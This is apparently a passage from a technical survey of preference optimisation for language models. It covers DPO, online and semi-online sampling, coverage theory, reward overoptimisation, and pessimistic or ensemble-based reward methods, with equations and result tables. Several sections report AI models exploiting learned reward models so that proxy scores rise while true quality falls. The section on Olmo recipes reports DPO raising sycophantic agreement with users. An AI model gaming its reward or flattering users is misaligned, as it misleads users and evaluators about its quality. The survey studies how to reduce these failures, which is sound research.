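Fresh responses can help even if nobody labels them. Song and colleagues trace DPO's need for global coverage to the fact that it enforces the KL penalty only on recorded responses. Their proof uses three responses, one of which the reference policy never gives. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for each of the other two. This error multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-1}$, so together they receive 37%, and the response that should never appear receives 63%. The KL divergence is then infinite, although the implicit reward is nearly correct on all the data.

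Sampling from the policy would expose the problem immediately. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), the method Song and colleagues propose, therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

HyPO computes the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and uses new responses at each step to estimate the KL divergence. The strength of the added KL penalty is set by $\lambda$. HyPO needs no reward model and no additional labels.

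Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models, from a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

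These are averages over three runs, and the gain is about two standard errors for the smaller model and more than five for the larger one. In a chat experiment that trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. DPO also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

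Song and colleagues report that PPO still achieves a higher win rate than HyPO on the summarisation task. Measuring the penalty on fresh samples therefore seems to account for only part of the advantage of online training.

### How fresh the responses need to be

Generating new responses after every update is slow, so it matters how old the training responses can be. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this by varying the refresh interval, $s$, while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics and on open-ended instructions.

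A program checked the final answer to each math problem. Each DPO pair combined a randomly chosen correct response with a randomly chosen incorrect one, and training skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. The open-ended instructions were 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A fixed reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the responses, and each pair combined the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model, so its data were on-policy only at the start of training.

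The table gives accuracy on three mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, uses an AI judge to compare responses.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | | |
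| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | | | | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved between 44% and 56% of online DPO's improvement on the mathematics tests, 24% on AlpacaEval 2 and 46% on Arena-Hard. When an older version of GPT-4 judged the responses on these two chat benchmarks, the share was about 45% on both. So fresh sampling roughly doubled the improvement in most of these comparisons.

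Most of this benefit did not require fully online training. In mathematics, refreshing the generating model every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after each one. For chat, that interval ($s = 100$) was too unstable with the settings used, but intervals of 5 and 10 gave results close to those of online DPO on most measures. A longer interval lets many machines generate responses in parallel without waiting for the latest update.

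The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less than how fresh the data was. GRPO scored 3.9 points higher than online DPO on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, but 5.1 points lower with the older judge. The differences in mathematics were within sampling error.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding a loss that trains the model to imitate the winning response, which RPO derives from pessimism. It did not help in online or semi-online mathematics training. They explain that the winning responses lost little probability in these runs, so there was little for the term to prevent.

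Online training on mathematics made the model's choice of the next token much less varied, and rewarding variety did not reliably prevent this. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, although checkpoint selection and AlpacaEval 2 both adjusted for length. Training on chat alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks together avoided that loss, reaching 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

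The mathematics results isolate the effect of fresh sampling less strictly than the experiment by Tang and colleagues does, because online training with a checker receives more correct information as well as newer responses. All the runs also started from the same model.

### How one round improves the next

Kim and colleagues explain how new labels and new responses can reinforce each other, which they call the coverage improvement principle. As the policy improves, it produces more of the responses that the best policy would give. Comparing those responses provides more information about the best policy, which makes the next update more accurate. This process involves no exploration bonus.

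Their analysis assumes that the policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ known features and the parameter $\theta^*$ gives the best policy. In each round, on-policy DPO samples $n$ pairs from the current policy, obtains labels that follow the true Bradley-Terry model, and fits a new policy to that batch. Let $r_k$ be a bound on the distance between the current parameters and $\theta^*$. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the best policy by any policy within distance $r$ of it, so that $C(0) = 1$. With high probability, the next bound is

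$$r_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}}.$$

The factor $A$ depends on the features, the range of the rewards and the accepted risk of failure, and it grows slowly with $n$.

For illustration, let $A = 10$ and $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a crude upper limit that Kim and colleagues derive. Suppose training starts at a distance of 3 and collects 1,000 comparisons per round.

| Rounds completed | Bound on the distance | Coverage $C$ for the next round |
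|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.3 |

The five rounds use 5,000 comparisons. If all 5,000 came from the starting model, the bound would be 0.90 instead of 0.11. Reaching 0.11 with data from the starting model would take about 315,000 comparisons.

The theorem shows that, with a large enough batch, the error falls at least geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. Coverage of the best policy by the starting model no longer affects this floor. If $R$ bounds the size of the parameters, reaching a distance of $\epsilon$ takes on-policy DPO a total on the order of

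$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C(R)\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right\}$$

comparisons, leaving out logarithmic factors in the first term. An offline learner needs on the order of $C(R)/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case, whatever method it uses. These rates assume that $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which keeps the rewards within a fixed range.

This process starts only if the batch exceeds a threshold, which is about 450 comparisons in the illustration. With 400, the bound after one round would be 3.2, which is worse than the starting distance. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the new policy covers the best policy any better than the old one did, so further rounds may not help.

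Training could still succeed by luck, but it can also stall, as in the two-response example from Xie and colleagues. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training needs an initial batch on the order of $C(R)$ when all the responses come from the starting model. Their principle therefore explains why learning speeds up once good responses appear, but very rare ones are still hard to find.

The required batch size can change during training. In the illustration, only about 74 comparisons are needed to make progress at a distance of 1. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more data early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the goal is precision.

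They also propose a sampler that avoids the threshold. Half of its data come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which they compute before training using G-optimal design, an idea from the design of experiments. This design chooses prompts and responses so that the comparisons measure every direction in the feature space reasonably well, including directions that the starting model's responses rarely cover.

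In the first round, the designed half makes the fitted policy accurate enough to cover the best policy. The second round uses samples from that policy to refine the estimate. Each round needs on the order of $dR^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, with no coverage factor. In the two-response example, the design would give both responses equal probability, so the rare one would appear immediately.

This sampler explores without optimism, since the design depends on the features and not on which responses might have high rewards. It would be difficult to use with a language model because the features must be known, and the current method solves a separate design problem for every prompt over all its possible responses. Kim and colleagues did not include the sampler in their experiments.

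They tested on-policy DPO on two tasks. In the first, a Pythia model with about a billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger Pythia model provided the labels. On-policy DPO ran for five rounds, while offline DPO made five passes over the data from the first round. The on-policy version had clearly higher win rates, averaged over five runs. The offline version stopped improving early and declined after its first pass.

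The second task was chat, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts. The starting model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0%. Offline DPO raised it to 41.3% after three passes, and on-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in successive rounds. Offline training achieved 69% of the on-policy improvement, and the remaining 4.2 points are about twice the sampling error. These results fit the theory but do not test its central mechanism, because the experiments did not measure coverage or vary the batch size around the threshold.

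Kim and colleagues also warn about replacing the reference policy in every round. If each round optimises the same reward perfectly, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$. This is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $K$, so as $K$ grows, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. In their chat experiment, REBEL, which replaces the reference policy each round, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrects for the accumulated reward reached 44.1% in the fifth round, but differences this small are within the sampling error.

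When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference policy fixed in online mathematics training, response lengths collapsed and the reward on validation problems fell within a single run. This is a practical reason to update the policy, but the theoretical risk from updating it grows with the number of rounds, so neither fixing nor updating it is safe in every case.

### When judging is easier than generating

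Kim and colleagues' theory assumes that a true judge labels each new batch. It does not explain the gap that Tang and colleagues found, because their online training used labels from a frozen preference model.

Swamy and colleagues offer an explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They first prove that, under idealised conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same result as DPO. This equivalence holds regardless of coverage, but it requires that the reward models and policies can represent the same reward functions, that training finds the exact optimum, and that the policy class contains the best policies.

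They nevertheless found a gap when they trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with the same DPO loss throughout. In what they call online DPO, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons selected the best and worst. GPT-4o compared the final summaries with human-written ones. The win rates are averages over three runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
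|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | |
| Online DPO with samples from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO with samples from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Offline DPO achieved about 80% of the improvement that online DPO made from the same starting model. Online DPO gained the other 6 points without new human labels.

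Swamy and colleagues attribute this difference to a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a summary is easier than writing a good one. A simple reward function can then capture the preferences, and a neural network can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Optimising that reward limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. DPO searches the whole set of policies directly, which requires more data. They propose that online training helps by making this restriction easy to apply.

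Several results support the idea. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies did. Among the smaller models, the likelihood was 0.593 for the reward model and 0.526 for the DPO policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training raised the win rate by only about half a point, which counts against the view that online data help mainly by making the optimisation easier.

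The explanation also predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes generation much simpler. Offline DPO had a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it only to 23.2%.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that the models could not see. A reward model that knew these references would make writing a high-scoring summary easy. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a round of online DPO changed this to 0.352.

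The two-word test does not distinguish this explanation from coverage. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset also covers them better. The ROUGE-L test distinguishes the two explanations more clearly because the summaries keep their usual length. However, a reward model without access to the references may give poor labels, in which case fresh samples would not help under either explanation.

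To limit the effect of where the original data came from, Swamy and colleagues built a dataset entirely from the starting model's own summaries, labeled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO on this dataset had a win rate of 56.8%. Using a reward model to choose the best and worst of 25 summaries from the same starting model gave 58.8%, so stronger contrast between the responses added little. Another round of training, with samples from the DPO-trained model, raised the win rate to 65.2%. Extra training may explain part of this gain, since a second pass of offline DPO added 2.5 points in the main experiment.

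The gap therefore does not depend on the offline responses coming from other models. Coverage could still contribute to it, because the DPO-trained model gives different responses from the starting model. But the frozen reward model adds no true labels, so the information gain that Kim and colleagues' theory relies on is absent.

Different explanations can apply to different kinds of training. When the reward model is frozen, any benefit of online training has to come from how it uses existing information, as Swamy and colleagues argue. When a program checks the answers, online training also gains new information, and checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap between online and offline training on tasks that require long plans, such as those for AI agents, but they did not test this prediction.

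### How published recipes combine the stages

Developers can train a model on both fixed and fresh data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code for its Olmo models, which makes their training unusually easy to examine. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages after the model has learned to predict text: supervised training, then DPO on a fixed dataset, then online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR scores the current model's responses with checks such as programs that test answers. For the reasoning models, the online stage also includes tasks without checkable answers.

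The DPO data come largely from other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the pairs, the winning response comes from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the losing one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. A GPT model judges another 125,000 pairs. The results of Tang and colleagues suggest a different choice of data, because they found that offline training improved most when the data included responses from the starting model.

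Ettinger and colleagues nevertheless report that their reasoning models improve at each stage. They say the DPO stage extends the model's reasoning beyond what supervised training alone achieves and prepares the model for reinforcement learning. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues give a general reason for this order, which is that responses from elsewhere can introduce behaviour the model would rarely produce itself, while online training corrects mistakes in the model's own responses. A fixed dataset from a stronger model can thus supply some of the rare good answers that passive sampling would miss.

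The offline stage can also introduce faults that the online stage does not correct. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model agrees with a user to please them, more than doubled after DPO and remained high through RLVR. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. Fresh samples can correct a fault only if the reward penalises it, and checking the final answer to a mathematics problem does not measure sycophancy.

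Two studies from October 2026 that retrained Olmo models show how the stages work in practice. The settings in *WildTrace* (2026) for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model are one pass of DPO over the fixed data, then 450 steps of GRPO. GRPO starts from the DPO model and samples eight responses to each prompt.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows the earlier OLMo 2 recipe, which has two RLVR stages after DPO. Generation and training run at the same time, so the responses can come from a slightly older copy of the model. Results from Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a short delay like this reduces accuracy only slightly.

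## Whether pessimism prevents reward overoptimisation in practice

Reward overoptimisation occurs when training against a learned reward for too long lowers the true quality of a policy's responses while the learned reward keeps rising. Pessimism should prevent this. VPO's accuracy on ARC-Challenge stayed steady, which is consistent with that prediction, but imitation of correct answers could also explain the result. Stronger tests measure quality with a separate judge.

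### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set the pattern for these tests. A large "gold" reward model takes the place of human judges, and a smaller proxy reward model learns from its labels. Training optimises the proxy, and the gold score shows what happens to quality. As the policy moves away from the starting model, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

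$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. All of the improvement is gone at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak.

In the same experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. In that setting, it had no clear advantage over stopping training early as a remedy for overoptimisation.

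Direct methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, but their implicit reward can be wrong in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates instead of gold scores and found that the same formula fits them, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the win rate at a given divergence but did not stop the win rate from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

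*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to the scaling law for reward optimisation. The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The resulting formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, and it also holds for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

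### Three ways to combine reward models

A standard reward model gives each response a single score and no estimate of its own error. As in the exploration methods that measure uncertainty, the spread of scores from several models provides a rough estimate. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to turn the scores into one reward:

- The mean rule averages the scores.
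- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the mean and subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores.

Averaging the reward models' scores is not pessimistic, since one model's large overestimate can raise the mean enough for the policy to exploit. The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score, avoids overestimation as long as at least one model does not overrate the response.

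The worst-case rule also requires the models to share a baseline, because comparisons do not determine the level of a model's rewards. Suppose one model gives response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, and a second model gives the reverse. If we add 3 to both of the second model's rewards, the first model's scores are the lowest for both responses, so the rule ranks A higher. If we subtract 3 instead, the second model's scores are the lowest, and the rule ranks B higher. Setting each model's average reward to zero on a common set of responses, as in VPO's calibration, removes this ambiguity.

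### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution $p$ and look for the single number that should replace it in the KL-regularised objective. For the pessimistic version, an imagined adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them:

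$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

The solution uses the same algebra as the closed form for the best policy. Let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$. The expression in braces then equals

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The first term is never negative and reaches zero at $Q = Q^*$, so the effective reward is

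$$\tilde r_{\text{pess}} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The closed form multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The optimistic version averages this factor over the uncertain reward, without an adversary, which is equivalent to using the reward $\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$.

When $\beta$ is very large, departing from $p$ costs the adversary too much, and the pessimistic formula reduces to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward that $p$ allows, which is the worst-case rule. If the reward has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}] = e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, so

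$$\tilde r_{\text{pess}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}, \qquad \tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the uncertainty-weighted rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. With a mean of 2, a variance of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the pessimistic reward is 1 and the optimistic reward is 3.

For other distributions, the variance rule is only an approximation. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a reward of 3 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

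| $\beta$ | Pessimistic formula | Mean minus variance/(2$\beta$) | Optimistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 2.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.36 | 2.89 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.60 | 2.98 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the variance rule gives a reward far below −1, the lowest score from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as the default for small ensembles, because the full shape of the distribution can't be estimated from a few models. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five models. Reducing that error to 20% would take 51 models.

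The formula also uses $\beta$ both to limit how far the policy moves and to set how strongly uncertainty lowers the reward. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two strengths need not be equal, but tie them together for simplicity. This choice has a large effect when $\beta$ is small. A standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.125 at $\beta = 1$ and by 1.25 at $\beta = 0.1$, where the closed form divides the response's odds by about 270,000.

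Another limitation is that the adversary changes each response's reward separately, which ignores cases in which two uncertain rewards must rise or fall together. In the max-min problem behind RPO, the adversary has to choose one reward function for all responses. Hahami and colleagues did not test the formula in training, so whether it improves on a tuned $\lambda$ is unknown.

### Errors that all the models share

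All three rules depend on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished responses. The experiments showed that optimising one reward model often fails to improve the score from another model trained on the same data. Combining models reduced this problem. Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different random seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

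Some reward hacking remained because all the models in the ensemble made similar errors. If every model scores a list one point too high, the variance between them is zero and all three rules also score the list one point too high, so adding more models of the same kind would not help.

Several later methods use other signs that a reward is unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling, drawing on random network distillation. In that technique, one network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on familiar inputs, and its errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar ones. The paper proves that this kind of pessimism improves on ordinary best-of-N sampling, but only in a simplified setting that it describes as unrealistic for language models.

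Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model, InfoRM, to compress each response into a representation that keeps only what helps predict preferences. They found that responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting model's responses in this representation, so they add a training penalty that grows with this distance. They prove that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the compressed space. A response can use unusual wording without being penalised, but the penalty would also miss an overrated response that lies close to the starting model's responses in the compressed space.

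*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method for direct training. PEPO trains several policies with a DPO-like loss on separate parts of the dataset, then combines them with a worst-case rule that favours responses on which they agree. For problems with a finite list of responses, PEPO, like χ²-preference optimisation, needs the data to cover only one good policy. Its drawback is that each policy learns from only a fraction of the comparisons.

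### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Another approach makes a single reward model pessimistic before policy training begins. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from the adversarial problem behind RPO, remove the KL penalty and consider only policies that use best-of-N sampling. Let $\pi_N^r$ be the policy that draws $N$ responses from a base model and keeps the one with the highest reward under $r$. Their method, PET, solves

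$$\min_r\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_N^r}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] + c\,\mathcal{L}_D(r)\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the loss on the comparisons and $c$ sets its weight. The maximisation over policies disappears because choosing by $r$ itself gives the highest average $r$ that any best-of-N policy can reach. In the experiments, each step finds the top-scoring of 64 responses and lowers its score relative to a response from the reference policy. The loss on the comparisons resists this change when the data support the high score.

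Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The table shows the results of PPO training against each reward model.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
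| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Training against the ordinary reward model without a KL penalty produced much worse summaries than those of the starting model, which won 25.6% of comparisons. Training against the pessimistic reward model avoided this collapse, so pessimism can replace the penalty. But its win rate was only 0.6 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary reward model with the penalty. If the two win rates were independent, that gap would equal two standard errors only with about 50,000 test posts. Using both pessimism and the penalty gave a lower win rate than using either alone.

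The benefit was clearer in best-of-N sampling, where PET raised the win rate by 2.6 to 9.8 points for N between 16 and 128. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PPO with the pessimistic reward scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with the ordinary reward and a KL penalty. That score measures only sentiment, so the text could have become worse in other ways without lowering it.

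The summarisation result goes beyond what the theory covers. Best-of-N sampling makes a response at most $N$ times as likely as under the base model, which limits the KL divergence to $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 3.2 when $N$ is 64. The theorem by Xu and colleagues applies only to such policies. PPO ended at a divergence of 114, a range in which the reward model had not been trained against an adversary. Its success there is encouraging, but has been shown only with small models on one task.

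### Pessimism about preferences

If preferences can be circular, the learner has to be pessimistic about win rates instead of rewards. The obvious method is to let an adversary choose both the opponent's response and any win rates consistent with the data. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can favour an unknown response. For example, if A always beats B and the data contain no comparison with C, the method can favour C.

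If the policy always gives A, the adversary can answer with C and assume that C always wins. The policy can only defend against this by giving C too, since a response ties with itself. But the adversary can also answer with A and assume that A always beats C. The worst-case win rate is therefore half the smaller of $\pi(A)$ and $\pi(C)$, so the pessimistic policy gives A and C half the time each, even though nobody has judged C.

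Gupta and colleagues solve this by restricting the opponent to policies that the data cover. Always giving A then guarantees a win rate of 50%. In general, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$P(\hat\pi \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac12 - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

against every covered policy $\pi$, where $C$ measures coverage and $\varepsilon$ bounds how much the plausible preference models disagree on the data. This does not contradict the impossibility result of Huang and colleagues, because their target is a policy that does well against every rival, including rivals missing from the data.

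The practical algorithm, Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O), trains the policy and an adversarial preference model $p$ together on the objective

$$p(\pi,\bar\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{data}}(\hat p\,\|\,p).$$

Here $p(\pi,\bar\pi)$ is the policy's predicted win rate against $\bar\pi$, a moving average of its past versions, and $\hat p$ is the best-fit preference model. Policy updates raise the objective and preference-model updates lower it. The last term grows as $p$ moves away from $\hat p$ on the data, so lowering the objective keeps the two close. The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would instead push $p$ away from $\hat p$. A variant called PRPO derives the win rates from a Bradley-Terry reward. The full method also pulls the opponent towards the data distribution, but the language model experiments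 left this out because the starting model was already similar to the data.

Gupta and colleagues used a 770-million-parameter T5 policy with a 3-billion-parameter preference model for summarisation, and 8-billion-parameter PaLM models for a chat assistant. They set $\beta$ to 0.00001, so protection against overoptimisation had to come almost entirely from the adversary. The baselines were DPO, REINFORCE (a standard policy gradient method), and Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism. For summarisation, REINFORCE worked best at $\beta = 0.1$ and DPO at $\beta = 1$, and both became much worse at 0.0001 and below.

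Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash compared the responses with those of the starting model. In summarisation, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates than the baselines and kept them through 20,000 training steps, while DPO declined. REINFORCE clearly overoptimised with $\beta$ at 0.01 or 0.001. Its reward model continued to predict a win rate near 100% while the win rate measured by Gemini fell.

On the assistant task, Nash-EMA matched the pessimistic methods, but its responses were 40% to 50% longer. More than half of its responses were lists, as were almost all of REINFORCE's. When the instructions to Gemini also asked for concise answers, P3O and PRPO did much better than Nash-EMA and REINFORCE.

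The summarisation results may overstate the benefit of pessimism. Gemini's instructions described a rater who prefers very short summaries, and models trained with the pessimistic methods wrote shorter summaries than the baselines. Gemini's verdicts also determined the settings and the best checkpoints. It is also unclear how far the policies moved from the starting model, because Gupta and colleagues state in one place that REINFORCE stayed closer to it than P3O and PRPO did, and in another that the pessimistic methods stayed closer. The experiment therefore does not settle whether pessimism allows the larger moves seen with PET.

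### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

Pessimism can also prevent useful improvement. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this happens because pessimistic methods maximise the policy's worst-case value. They instead minimise its worst-case regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best policy under the same plausible reward.

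Suppose an adversary may change the learned rewards $\hat r_i$ for one prompt by a total of at most $\delta$. To reduce the policy's value, it subtracts $\delta$ from the most common response. To increase regret, it adds $\delta$ to a response that the policy should then have given more often. The two criteria are

$$\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_i \pi_i\hat r_i - \delta\max_i \pi_i\Big\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\pi\Big\{\delta + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i\big) - \sum_i \pi_i\hat r_i\Big\}.$$

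The table shows the best policies when A, B and C have learned rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| $\delta$ | Worst-case value: A, B, C | Worst-case regret: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.58, 0.33, 0.08 |

The penalty on value depends only on the largest probability, so the policy spreads probability evenly across responses even when the reward model scores one higher than the others. The regret criterion keeps more of the learned ranking.

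Wang and colleagues prove that the regret criterion yields at least as much true reward whenever the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, but in that case always giving the top-ranked response would do even better. The theorem therefore shows that caution about regret sacrifices less true reward, but not that it protects better when the ranking is wrong.

During GRPO training, the method adds a bonus to the learned reward. The bonus is largest for responses with a high learned reward but a low probability under the current policy. Worst-case reasoning about regret thus produces something like an exploration bonus, because the adversary can increase regret through responses that may be good but that the policy rarely produces. In the full version, $\delta$ grows as the policy moves away from the starting model.

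Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on assistant prompts without a KL penalty. They used a small proxy reward model for training and a larger gold reward model to measure improvement over the starting model. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives the highest gold score each method reached, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold score | KL divergence at the peak |
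|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus on one response | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM, without the later distance penalty | 0.87 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Worst-case value had the lowest score, which supports the claim that ordinary pessimism can be too cautious. But the regret criterion alone does not explain the best result, because giving the whole bonus to one sampled response scored below GRPO. Both ensembles did worse than PPO with a single reward model. Subtracting the variance improved on the plain mean by only 0.06, so pessimism helped the ensembles little, if at all.

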